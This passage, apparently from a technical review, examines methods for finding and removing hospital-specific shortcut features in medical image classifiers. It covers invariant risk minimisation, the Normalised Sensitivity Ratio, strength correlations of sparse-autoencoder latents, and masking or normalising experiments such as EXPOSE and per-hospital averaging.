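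The number of subsets is another obstacle, since an autoencoder with 12,288 latents has 2 to the power 12,288 of them. Peters and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with measurements of 6,170 yeast genes. For each target gene, they first picked ten candidate causes with a faster method and then tested subsets of at most three. Such a shortcut weakens the guarantee, because the first step may throw out a true cause.

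Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) raise two more objections in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The method assumes that its variables could sensibly cause one another, which is not true of pixels. It also compares the distribution of errors, so it can reject the true causes just because Y is noisier in one environment, as it might be at a hospital with careless labelling. Commentators in *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) welcomed the use of invariance but noted that the output of causal discovery in general is hard to check with the data at hand, so an analyst may not know whether to trust it.

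### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation to learn its own variables from raw inputs. It trains a network to compute features for which the same classifier is best in every environment (here, every hospital). With the usual measures of error, this means that images with the same feature values must have the same probability of disease at every hospital.

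In their introductory example, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁, and of the noise in Y, is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A linear prediction of Y from X₁ has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while one from X₂ has a coefficient of 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. Only X₁ gives an invariant rule, so the method should keep X₁ and discard X₂.

The discarded variable here is an effect of Y, and so is every real feature when Y is a biopsy result. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all the environments they allow only if it relies solely on direct causes of Y. Some of those environments change how Y produces its effects, for example by making a disease look different on X-rays. Across a narrower range of hospitals, where the disease looks the same and is equally common, a real feature can still be invariant.

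Comparing strengths does not require disease to be equally common at both hospitals, which is a demanding condition. Strength compares diseased with healthy images, regardless of how many there are of each. Suppose a real feature has a strength of 1, and the diseased and healthy images each have the same normal distribution of values at both hospitals. An image whose value lies halfway between the diseased and healthy averages favours neither diagnosis, so its probability of disease equals the hospital's overall rate. In the study by Zech and colleagues, that rate was almost 30 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. A classifier based on this feature alone would therefore not be invariant, although the feature's strength is the same at both hospitals.

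To train a network, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty:

loss = sum over environments of ( R(Φ) + λ·[slope of R(w·Φ) at w = 1]² )

Φ is the network's output score, R is its average error in one environment (here, a hospital), and w is a number that rescales the score. If changing w slightly from 1 would reduce the error at some hospital, the slope of the error there is not zero, and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

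"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its penalty on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a classifier using only the digit's shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Each digit was red or green, and its colour matched its label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. In the model above, g for colour is therefore 0.6, 0.8 and −0.8. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, so it had mostly learned colour. The penalised network scored 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given the digits in grey.

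The proof behind the method is narrower than that result suggests. For linear models with d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent directions, it requires more than d − r + d/r environments, which must also differ from one another in enough ways. With ten inputs and five directions, that means at least eight hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried to prove a similar result for nonlinear networks but could not.

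Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that the difficulty is more than a gap in the proof. Their model is close to the one in this section. The label produces invariant features, whose class averages are the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose class averages vary. An invariant feature therefore has c = 0, and an environmental one has a = 0 and a changing g. They assume unlimited data and a disease that is equally common everywhere, both of which favor the method.

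Suppose first that the image is a linear mixture of these features. If there are more hospitals than environmental features, invariant risk minimisation finds exactly the best classifier that uses only invariant features. This is the same count as before, K + 1 hospitals for K conditions. With too few hospitals, its solution relies on environmental features, and some classifier that uses only environmental features has a lower training error than the best invariant one. Camelyon17-WILDS has three training hospitals, which would be enough for only two environmental features, and stains alone probably differ between laboratories in more than two ways.

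The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that almost satisfies the penalty and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one at the training hospitals. At a hospital that differs enough from these, it makes the same predictions as an ordinary network on nearly all images. If the correlation between the environmental features and the label is reversed there, as it was for colour in the digits test, its accuracy is close to zero. To prevent this, the training hospitals would have to cover roughly the whole range of possible hospitals, and an ordinary network trained on them would then do about as well. Similar results hold for several later variants of the method.

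These results are about training, where an optimiser searches all possible combinations for one that looks invariant. The ranking applies to a fixed list of features that weren't built to be stable, so the problem is weaker there. But picking the steadiest few of thousands of latents is also a search, and with two hospitals some spurious latents are likely to pass because their conditions happened to offset each other.

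Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, object that invariance-based methods need many environments, and that invariance need not imply causality anyway. They argue that no existing method can reliably separate spurious from true features without a perfect intervention, which sets a feature directly, regardless of what normally influences it. They try to imitate such an intervention using a single environment. They train an ordinary network, assume that it has learned the spurious feature, and then select images so that each of its two predictions is right exactly half the time. A second network trained on these images can no longer use whatever the first one used. This replaces the invariance assumption with an assumption about what the first network learned. If it had learned the disease, the selection would prevent the second network from using the disease's signs.

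### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

Retraining is no help to a hospital that has bought a finished classifier. The reliance-based score that Vlontzos and colleagues propose, the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR), needs only the classifier's outputs and images from several sites. In symbols, with site r as the reference, the classifier's sensitivity to feature j at site e is

Sⱼ(e) = average of | f(x with feature j replaced) − f(x) |

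where f is the classifier's output, x is an image's feature values at site e, and the replacement is a random value of feature j from site r. The ratio is then

NSRⱼ = variance of Sⱼ(e) / (mean of Sⱼ(e))²

with the variance and the mean taken over all sites except the reference. If f is linear with weight wⱼ on the feature, then Sⱼ(e) is |wⱼ| times the average distance between a value at site e and a value at the reference. The weight cancels in the ratio, so a feature that the classifier uses only slightly gets the same score as one it uses heavily.

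The identification theorem assumes a linear model in which causal features have the same normal distribution and determine the outcome by the same rule at every site. Each spurious feature depends on the causal features, with added noise and a shift βₑ that is the same for all images from site e. A causal feature's average distance to the reference is then the same at every site, so its NSR is exactly 0, while a spurious feature's distance grows with the size of βₑ − βᵣ, so its NSR is above 0. The theorem also requires that the classifier give every feature some weight and that the sites not all be equally far from the reference.

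With two sites, setting the reference aside leaves only one. The variance of a single number is zero, so every feature scores 0. Three sites can fail in the same way, as two sets of shifts show. In both sets, Vlontzos and colleagues use site 3 as the reference and compare their ratio with a one-feature version of the invariant risk minimisation penalty. In their model, this penalty depends on how much the squared shifts vary.

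| Shifts at sites 1, 2 and 3 | Distances from site 3 | Squared shifts | NSR | Invariant risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 0 | misses the feature | detects it |
| −1, 1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 1, 1, 1 | detects it | misses it |

For a spurious feature with a spread of 1, the first set of shifts gives an average distance of 1.40 at both remaining sites, and the second set gives 2.10 at one and 1.13 at the other. In simulations, NSR ranked spurious features above causal ones with an AUC of 0.47 for the first set, which is about chance, and 1.00 for the second. The penalty's AUC was 1.00 for the first set and 0.87 for the second. In theory, the penalty should have been at chance on the second set. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute the 0.87 to sampling error that differed by chance between causal and spurious features.

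These results depend on which site is the reference. If it is site 1, the shifts (1, −1, 0) put the other two sites at distances 2 and 1 from it, and NSR detects the feature. The shifts (−1, 1, 1) put both at distance 2, and NSR misses the feature. To guard against this, Vlontzos and colleagues suggest computing the ratio with each site as the reference and taking the highest.

When the shifts are small, the ratio also falls with the fourth power of the shift, so halving the shift divides the ratio by about 16. The ratio falls in the same way for a feature that is mostly causal with a small spurious part, and such a feature can look fully causal.

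Vlontzos and colleagues' tests on real data give only modest support. In the bike-sharing records, their best versions had a precision of 0.75 among the seven top-ranked features, but a random ranking would average 0.67 because eight of the twelve features counted as causal. Temperature was one of the eight, and its average differed by 6.2 to 9.4 °C across the periods they used as sites, which breaks the assumption that causal features have the same distribution everywhere. On the wine data, the best precision was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for a random ranking.

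Even where its assumptions hold, NSR measures only how much the classifier's sensitivity to a feature varies between sites, using a formula that contains no labels. The ranking measures how well the feature separates diseased from healthy images at each site. The two can disagree completely, because the shift βₑ in the theorem is a constant offset for the whole site, like bₛ, and cancels out of the strength. All the spurious features that the theorem covers would therefore keep their strength at every hospital and pass the ranking.

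Conversely, a feature like C can vary greatly in strength between hospitals and still have an NSR of 0, the score of a causal feature. In a hypothetical example, half the patients at each of three hospitals are diseased, and 40% of images carry the portable machine's trace. The trace is on 70% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones at the first hospital, 42.5% and 37.5% at the second, and 55% and 25% at the third, so g is 0.6, 0.05 and 0.3. But the feature's overall distribution is the same at all three, so its NSR is 0 for a linear classifier.

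A real feature can look spurious when the disease is more common at one hospital than another. If the disease raises a feature's average from 0 to 2, the overall average is 0.1 at a hospital where 5% of patients are ill, 0.4 where 20% are, and 1.0 where half are. The feature's strength is the same at all three hospitals, but its distribution shifts, so its NSR is generally above zero. A developer can remove this effect by sampling equal numbers of diseased and healthy images from each hospital before computing the ratio. This doesn't help if patients at one hospital are sicker than at another, because the feature's distribution then differs among the diseased images. That difference also changes aⱼ, so it affects the ranking as well.

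## What does a correlation between validation and held-out strengths show?

An autoencoder can have thousands of latents, too many to discuss one at a time, so a single number is a convenient way to summarise how two hospitals compare. The *strength correlation* is Pearson's r taken over features. Each feature j contributes one pair of numbers, its validation strength vⱼ and its held-out strength hⱼ:

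r = Σ(vⱼ − v̄)(hⱼ − h̄) / √( Σ(vⱼ − v̄)² · Σ(hⱼ − h̄)² )

Here v̄ and h̄ are the averages over all features. An r of 1 means the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means they show no linear trend.

A high r indicates that features with above-average strength at the validation hospital tend to have above-average strength at the held-out one. It does not show that any particular feature transfers. For the invented features A to H, r is 0.86, which would usually be considered strong agreement, even though C lost 92% of its strength. Without C, r is 0.998. Spearman's coefficient, which uses ranks instead of strengths, is 0.81 with C and 1 without it. An r of 0.86 alone does not show whether one feature lost most of its strength or all eight changed a little.

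### Noise and selection can lower the correlation

Strengths measured on a limited number of patients contain sampling error, and this error lowers r even if every feature transfers perfectly. The size of the effect depends on the *reliability* of the measurements at each hospital:

R = variance of true strengths / (variance of true strengths + variance of sampling error)

If the errors at the two hospitals are independent, then

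r_observed = r_true · √(R_v · R_h)

where R_v is the reliability at the validation hospital and R_h the reliability at the held-out one. Suppose the true strengths are identical at both hospitals and have a standard deviation of 0.28 across features. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients at the validation hospital, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so R_v is 0.8. With only 25 of each at the held-out hospital, the error is twice as large and R_h is 0.5. The true correlation of 1 then appears as 0.63.

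A developer can estimate reliability by splitting one hospital's patients at random into two halves, measuring every feature in each half, and correlating the two sets of strengths. This correlation, c, is the reliability of a half-sized sample, and the reliability of the full sample is 2c/(1 + c). In the example, the two halves of the validation hospital would correlate at 0.67, which gives the correct reliability of 0.8. Dividing the observed r by √(R_v · R_h) estimates what r would be without noise. For tissue patches, the developer has to split by slide or patient, because otherwise the estimated reliability is too high and the correction too small.

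Restricting the comparison to the top features also lowers r, because the remaining validation strengths vary less while the noise stays the same. If strengths follow a normal distribution and r is 0.8 over all features, it falls to about 0.48 among the top 10% by validation strength. An r for "the top 100 latents" is therefore not comparable with an r for all of them.

### Regression to the mean

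A feature near the top of the validation ranking probably got there partly by luck, so its strength will tend to be lower in any new sample, even a new sample from the same hospital. If true strengths and errors are both normally distributed, the best prediction of a feature's true strength is

average strength + R_v · (measured strength − average strength)

If the average strength is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.8, a feature with a measured strength of 1.2 has an expected strength of 0.4 + 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 1.04 at another hospital, assuming that it transfers perfectly. A small drop is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. With 100 patients in each group at both hospitals, 95% of such features would have a measured held-out strength between about 0.65 and 1.4. A drop to 0.1, like C's, is far outside that range.

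The same effect makes weak features look stronger at another hospital. A feature measured at 0.1 would have a predicted strength of 0.16 there. If someone sorts features by how much strength they lost between hospitals, those with the highest initial measurements will tend to come first for this reason alone.

The prediction assumes that true strengths follow a single bell-shaped distribution. If nearly all features are useless and a handful are strong, a middling measured strength such as 0.5 is more likely than the formula implies to come from a useless feature that scored well by chance. A developer can avoid the assumption by ranking features on half of the validation patients and measuring their strength again on the other half. The second half isn't used to choose the features, so a feature that transfers should have the same strength there and at the held-out hospital, on average.

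### What can raise the correlation

Changing the list of features changes r, even though the strengths of A to H stay the same.

| Features | r |
|---|---|
| A to H | 0.86 |
| A to H and 92 features with zero strength at both hospitals | 0.93 |
| A to H and nine copies of A | 0.95 |
| A to H and nine copies of C | 0.48 |

The 92 useless features raise r because they all sit at the same point, far from A and B, which strengthens the overall trend. They raise Spearman's coefficient even more, from 0.81 to above 0.99. In both cases C has still lost 92% of its strength. Real measurements of useless features would scatter around zero instead of being exactly zero. With 100 patients in each group, 92 such features would on average lower Pearson's r to about 0.74. Whether useless features raise or lower r therefore depends on how precisely the developer measures them, and r can differ between two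 studies just because one of them dropped its inactive features.

An autoencoder may use several latents for nearly the same pattern, and these copies affect r. Splitting a stable pattern into ten latents raises r, and splitting an unstable one lowers it. *GeoSAE*, which compared two brain MRI cohorts, measures redundancy as the average absolute correlation between pairs of latents, and reports 0.156 for a standard autoencoder and 0.009 for its own version. An average over the 12,880 pairs among 161 latents could be that low even if a few latents were near copies, so it is safer to group highly correlated latents and count each group once.

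Overlap between the hospitals also raises r. If the same images make up half of each hospital's sample, perhaps because patients moved between the two and their scans went with them, the sampling errors are no longer independent, and the measured strengths of useless features would correlate at about 0.5. Shared equipment and habits can raise r too, because shortcuts common to both hospitals count toward it just as real features do. If both hospitals used the portable machine in the same way, C would keep its strength of 1.2 and r would be 0.998.

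The correlation of 0.89 in *GeoSAE* illustrates several of these problems. It compares each latent's age-adjusted correlation with diagnosis between the cohort used to train the autoencoder (1,974 participants) and a second cohort (690 participants). The comparison included only latents active in both cohorts. A latent that detected a mark found only in the first cohort would not activate in the second, so the comparison would leave out one of the clearest possible failures.

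*GeoSAE* also reports that the 16 most frequently active latents had similar activation levels in the two cohorts (r = 0.97), and presents this as evidence that they reflect stable biology rather than artefacts of one cohort. But activation levels don't involve the diagnosis. A latent that responds to a common scanner artefact could be equally active in both cohorts, and some latents were associated with the scanner's manufacturer. Others were associated with Alzheimer's drugs: 26 of the 161 latents with memantine and 17 with donepezil. *GeoSAE* attributes this to the drugs' effects on brain structure, but it could also arise because most people who take these drugs have the disease. Under either explanation, the association could recur wherever doctors prescribe the drugs to similar patients, so a high r would not distinguish between the two.

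*GeoSAE* reports a correlation of r = 0.89 with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, which treats each latent as an observation. This is evidence that the strengths in these two cohorts are related. It is weaker support for a claim about other hospitals, because the two cohorts provide only one comparison, however many latents there are. A developer needs more held-out hospitals to find out how much r varies between them, and should resample patients to estimate the uncertainty in r at any one hospital.

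### Slope, intervals and a scatter plot

Suppose every feature has half its validation strength at the held-out hospital, perhaps because the images there are much noisier. The points still lie on a straight line, so r is 1. It is also 1 if every strength falls by 0.3, even though D would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 and F would reverse from 0.2 to −0.1. Neither kind of loss affects r because its calculation subtracts the averages and divides by the spreads.

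These changes appear in the slope and intercept of the line that best predicts held-out strength from validation strength. In the first case the slope is 0.5, and in the second the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.3. For the original table the slope is 0.82, or 0.93 without C. Error in the validation strengths also flattens the line, multiplying its slope by their reliability, R_v. With a reliability of 0.8, perfect transfer would produce a slope of 0.8, and a slope of 0.4 would mean that features had lost about half their strength. Noise at the held-out hospital scatters the points but does not change the slope on average.

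Lin's concordance correlation measures how close the points come to the line of equal strengths, so it reflects both r and these losses. If the strengths of A to H all halved, it would be 0.64, while r would be 1. But it is one number for the whole list, so it cannot identify C.

To tell which features changed between hospitals, a developer needs a confidence interval for each feature's change in strength. With 100 patients in each group at both hospitals, C's drop of 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.21, which gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.5. B's drop of 0.1 has an interval from about −0.35 to 0.55, so these data are consistent with both perfect transfer and the loss of a third of its strength. Testing thousands of features also produces false discoveries. If 12,288 latents all transferred perfectly, about 600 of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero. A Bonferroni correction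 would require a drop of about 4.6 standard errors, which C's still exceeds. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* points out that researchers face the same problem when they test thousands of latents by changing them and watching the model's output.

A scatter plot of held-out strength against validation strength shows all of this. A uniform loss tilts the cloud of points below the diagonal, noise widens it, and near copies form clumps. C is alone near the bottom, below features with similar validation strength.

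### The same idea applied to whole models

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar correlation in which each point is a trained model instead of a feature. One axis shows the model's accuracy on new images from the same source as its training data (*in-distribution* accuracy), and the other shows its accuracy on images from elsewhere (*out-of-distribution* accuracy). Miller and colleagues ran the largest early study in 2021, with more than 3,000 models. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

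On many datasets, the models lay almost exactly on a line when their accuracy on new images was plotted against their in-distribution accuracy. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in-distribution accuracy explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a re-created test set (R² = 0.997). For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. It was lower for animal photographs from new camera locations: 0.881 for models pretrained on other images and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. The lines did not follow the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, so accuracy on the new images could be highly predictable from in-distribution accuracy and still be much lower.

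The probit scale connects these plots to discriminative strength. If a classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in diseased and healthy images, and its threshold is halfway between the two averages, its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where d is the strength of its score, so the probit of its accuracy is d/2. If eight classifiers each used one of the features A to H, with the threshold reset at each hospital, their validation and held-out probit accuracies would therefore also have a correlation of 0.86. Despite this correlation, someone choosing by validation accuracy would pick the classifier using C over the one using D, even though the first would fall from 73% accuracy to 52% on held-out data while the second would stay at 66%.

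Miller and colleagues' mathematical model shows how a precise line can arise. In it, moving to new data multiplies the difference between the class averages by α and the noise by γ, and shifts the averages in a random direction. For linear classifiers with many inputs, the probit of the new accuracy is then close to α/γ times the probit of the old accuracy. If α/γ is 0.5, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 79% and one with 90% falls to 74%, but their order stays the same. This resembles the uniform loss that r over features cannot detect. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. That is doubtful for a shortcut, because training at one hospital favours classifiers that use the scanner mark, and moving to another hospital changes that mark.

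The Camelyon17-WILDS tissue images were one of the exceptions, because accuracy at the unseen hospital varied too widely between models to follow a precise trend. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and pretraining on ordinary photographs did not strengthen the correlation. Heavily altering the training images at random reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it.

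In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same tissue data and found a downward trend in some cases. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, using ten new random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the unseen one. These classifiers covered a narrow range of accuracy at the training hospitals, so the researchers also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features from one another. These covered a wider range, and in some plots accuracy at the unseen hospital rose with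 accuracy at the training hospitals up to a point and then fell.

When Teney and colleagues put all ten networks in one plot and kept only classifiers trained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. The choice of models can therefore hide a trade-off, much as the choice of features changes r. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations to varying degrees in four of five other datasets. Their explanation is that adding a spurious feature can lower a model's error on familiar data and raise it on new data. They say it is difficult to estimate how often this happens in practice.

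Label errors can produce the same reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. Models that completely fitted a training set with noisy labels showed an inverse trend between the two accuracies. The trend was positive when the labels were clean or when training on the noisy labels stopped early. This may matter for medical classifiers, since labels extracted from radiology reports contain errors.

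A positive trend over all patients can also hide a negative one among some of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for subsets of the new data where the usual positive trend does not hold. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, according to *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' university (MIT EECS). Searching this way makes it easier to find such a subset by chance, so any that turns up should be checked on patients who weren't part of the search. In their preprint's abstract, the researchers call the positive correlation "often" an artefact of pooling unlike images, but in the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference they say only that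 it "can be" one.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compared 44 models on chest X-rays, using labelled images from NIH as the source. On a probit scale, the correlation between AUC on the NIH images and AUC on an external dataset was 0.796 for VinDr-CXR (from Vietnam), 0.785 for CheXpert (from Stanford) and 0.832 for MIMIC-CXR. These correspond to R² values of 0.62 to 0.69, well below those for CIFAR-10. The correlation was only 0.450 for a fourth dataset, labelled only for pneumonia, which Mahbub and Biswas attribute to comparing an average over many diseases with a score for one.

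They also tried to predict which models would fall above or below the trend. For each model, they compared how much the outputs changed between two X-rays of the same patient with how much the outputs changed between different patients. Models with relatively steady outputs for the same patient tended to do better than expected from their NIH scores, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.51 on the three main external datasets. So some of the scatter around the trend reflects differences between models that a developer can measure without images from the new hospital.

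Even when the correlation is 0.8, the model with the higher validation score can do worse on held-out data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compared two standard networks for detecting pneumothorax and found that the one with the higher AUC on familiar data had the lower AUC on data from elsewhere. It concludes that in-domain AUC does not predict robustness. Two models are too few to establish that, and the 44 models in *STAMP* show a clear positive trend. But the comparison does show that the model with the best internal score can be the wrong choice for data from elsewhere.

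## Does removing hospital-dependent features improve results at a new hospital?

A developer who finds hospital-dependent features can remove them and retrain the classifier's last layer on the rest. Several research groups have tried something similar, but they mostly targeted features that reveal which hospital or scanner an image came from. Those may not be the features that become less predictive at another hospital.

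### Revealing the hospital and losing strength

Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have the disease. At the first hospital, feature P averages 0 in healthy images and 1 in diseased images. The second hospital's scanner adds 3 to every value of P, so the averages there are 3 and 4. The spread within each group is 1. Feature Q detects the portable machine's trace from the earlier example, which appears on 40% of images at both hospitals. At the first hospital, the trace is on 70% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones. At the second, it is on 42.5% of diseased images and 37.5% of healthy ones.

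| Feature | AUC for telling the hospitals apart | AUC for disease, first hospital | AUC for disease, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

A filter based on how well a feature identifies the hospital would remove P and keep Q, while a filter based on unstable strength would remove Q and keep P.

P can still cause errors. A threshold of 0.5 works well at the first hospital, but at the second it would label about 99% of healthy images as diseased. If disease were more common at one of the hospitals, a classifier trained on both could also use P to recognise the hospital, as happened in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. But removing P discards a real sign of disease. Subtracting each hospital's average from P would remove the offset and keep the sign.

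### How much hospital signal do networks carry?

Hospital signal is nearly everywhere in chest X-rays. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease using four public datasets, one or two at a time. A linear classifier trained on each network's last activations before the output almost always identified the dataset correctly, even for datasets the network had not been trained on. The same activations gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease itself. A network trained directly to identify the dataset was right 73% of the time when given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, compared with 25% for guessing among the four.

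Compton and colleagues also compared networks trained on images from one hospital with networks trained on images from two. They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of its accuracies on diseased and healthy images from each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 cases, even though the test images came from the same two hospitals. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose on images that could be classified correctly by guessing from the hospital and fell on the others, as would be expected if the network were using the hospital as a shortcut.

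As a remedy, they discarded images until disease was equally common at both hospitals. This leaves the hospital signal in the images but makes it useless on its own for predicting the label. Balancing gave better results than the unbalanced training data in 45 of the 47 cases, but better results than training on a single hospital in only 33. It failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Yet the hospital was hardest to identify from the atelectasis networks, with 93% accuracy compared with 99% for the others. One disease is weak evidence, but in this case a weaker hospital signal did not make the problem easier to fix.

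Researchers have found similar signals in pathology foundation models, large networks trained on unlabelled tissue images for reuse in many tasks. Such a model turns each patch of tissue into a list of numbers, and a developer trains a small classifier on those numbers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the numbers predicted the hospital more accurately than the cancer type. When classifiers mistook one cancer for another, images of the other cancer from the same hospital caused the error.

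*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 20 models and scored each with a robustness index. The index is calculated from every patch's nearest neighbours, which are the patches with the most similar numbers. Among the neighbours that match the patch in either tissue class or hospital but not both, it is the share that match in tissue class. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Standardising the images' colours and then correcting the numbers for hospital differences did not eliminate the drops in performance between hospitals.

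Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured both signals in 20 models on 20,400 patches of lymph node tissue. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class, was 0.93 to 0.99 for telling tumour from normal tissue and 0.91 to 1.00 for naming the hospital. As both signals were strong in every model, they also measured which one dominates. For each patch, they computed

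margin = (d_hospital − d_tissue) / (d_hospital + d_tissue)

where d_tissue is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from other hospitals, and d_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the other class from the same hospital. A positive margin means that tissue class matters more than hospital. The median margin ranged from 0.20 for two models, Virchow2 and CONCH, to −0.44 for Hibou-L. CONCH and Hibou-L recognised tumour equally well, so accuracy on tumour would not have revealed the difference.

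Models with higher margins also lost less accuracy to a shortcut. Grisi and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on data in which they made the hospital increasingly correlated with the tissue class. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets when the test images came from the training hospitals, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from elsewhere. The correlation is weaker at new hospitals because accuracy there also falls for reasons other than the engineered shortcut. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that removing hospital signal from any one of them would help.

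### Masking latents that reveal the scanner

*EXPOSE* reports an experiment of that kind on small samples of prostate tissue. The task was to predict whether a patient would relapse within five years of having the prostate removed. All the images came from one medical centre, which prepared and scanned them in six ways:

- the standard way (slices 2.5 micrometres thick, usual staining times, one make of scanner)
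- the same slices on a second make of scanner
- slices 1 micrometre thick
- slices 10 micrometres thick
- staining for 40 and 10 minutes with the two dyes, instead of 4 minutes and 80 seconds
- the standard preparation and scanner, but tissue from a different part of the prostate

These versions imitate differences between laboratories. They do not imitate differences in patients, referral habits or labelling, which also separate real hospitals.

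The method has four steps.

1. A pathology network turns each patch into 768 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder turns those into 3,840 latents, which the researchers average over the whole sample.
2. A linear classifier learns to tell the two scanners apart. The researchers rank the latents by their weight in favour of the second scanner.
3. They mask the top k latents by setting them to zero.
4. They train a linear relapse classifier on the remaining latents, using standard images only, and test it on all six versions.

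Both scanners imaged the same 8,141 samples, so differences between patients could not affect which latents the scanner classifier selected. Such differences could affect the selection when the images come from two hospitals with different patients.

The table gives the AUC for relapse, averaged over five training runs. The seen settings are the two scanners from step 2, and the unseen settings are the other four versions.

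| Latents masked | Seen settings | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original 768 numbers, no autoencoder | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 0.607 |
| 256 | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 1,024 | 0.695 | 0.602 |
| 2,048 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| 3,000 | 0.686 | 0.617 |
| 3,500 | 0.692 | 0.622 |

In the seen settings, the AUC peaks at 256 masked latents and is below its unmasked value from 2,048 onwards. On the validation images, masking starts to hurt earlier, at 1,024. In the unseen settings, masking up to 512 latents changes little, masking 1,024 lowers the AUC, and masking 3,500, which leaves 340, gives the best result.

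*EXPOSE* presents this as evidence that removing acquisition signal makes the classifier more robust. The gain over the unmasked latents is small, at 0.013, and part of it only makes up for what the autoencoder lost, because the gain over the original 768 numbers is about 0.007. The largest improvement, from 0.655 to 0.677, was on tissue from a different part of the prostate, where the scanner, slice thickness and staining were standard. If the masking worked by removing signs of the scanner, the largest gain should not have come from images made on the training scanner. On the thinnest slices, the masked classifier scored 0.586, below the 0.605 obtained with the original numbers.

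A simpler explanation is that a classifier with 340 inputs is less prone to overfitting than one with 3,840. Masking 3,500 latents at random would test this, but *EXPOSE* reports random masking only for a different measure. That measure compares how often neighbouring samples share a relapse label with how often they share an acquisition setting. Masking the scanner latents improved it, while masking up to 1,024 random latents hardly changed it. So the ranking does find latents that carry acquisition signal, but it is unclear whether removing them, rather than using fewer inputs, improved the relapse predictions.

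Choosing k is also a problem. A developer with data from only the two seen settings would choose 256, which did best on the validation images from both scanners. In the unseen settings, k = 256 gives an AUC of 0.610, slightly worse than using no autoencoder. The value 3,500 looks best only in tests on the unseen settings.

The experiment could not have removed a scanner shortcut either. Every image used to train the relapse classifier came from the same scanner, so the scanner had no correlation with relapse in training. A feature like C in the constructed table is a different problem. It predicts disease at one hospital because of how staff there use a machine, and *EXPOSE* did not rank latents in a way that would find it.

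### Subtracting each hospital's average

*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* reports a leave-one-site-out test on 5,036 slides of malignant and normal stomach tissue from five hospitals in South Korea. To remove hospital signal without dropping any features, the researchers averaged each of the foundation model's 4,608 features at each hospital, then subtracted those averages from every patch from that hospital.

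They also tried two stronger adjustments. CORAL makes the variances and correlations of the numbers match between hospitals. Whitening rescales and mixes the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance at every hospital. To see how much hospital signal was left, the researchers tried to predict each slide's hospital from its 15 nearest neighbours. Always guessing the largest hospital would be right 52% of the time.

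| Adjustment | Accuracy in naming the hospital | Average AUC at the left-out hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.8204 |
| Subtract the hospital's average | 0.709 | 0.8274 |
| CORAL | 0.587 | 0.8144 |
| Whitening | 0.570 | 0.8248 |

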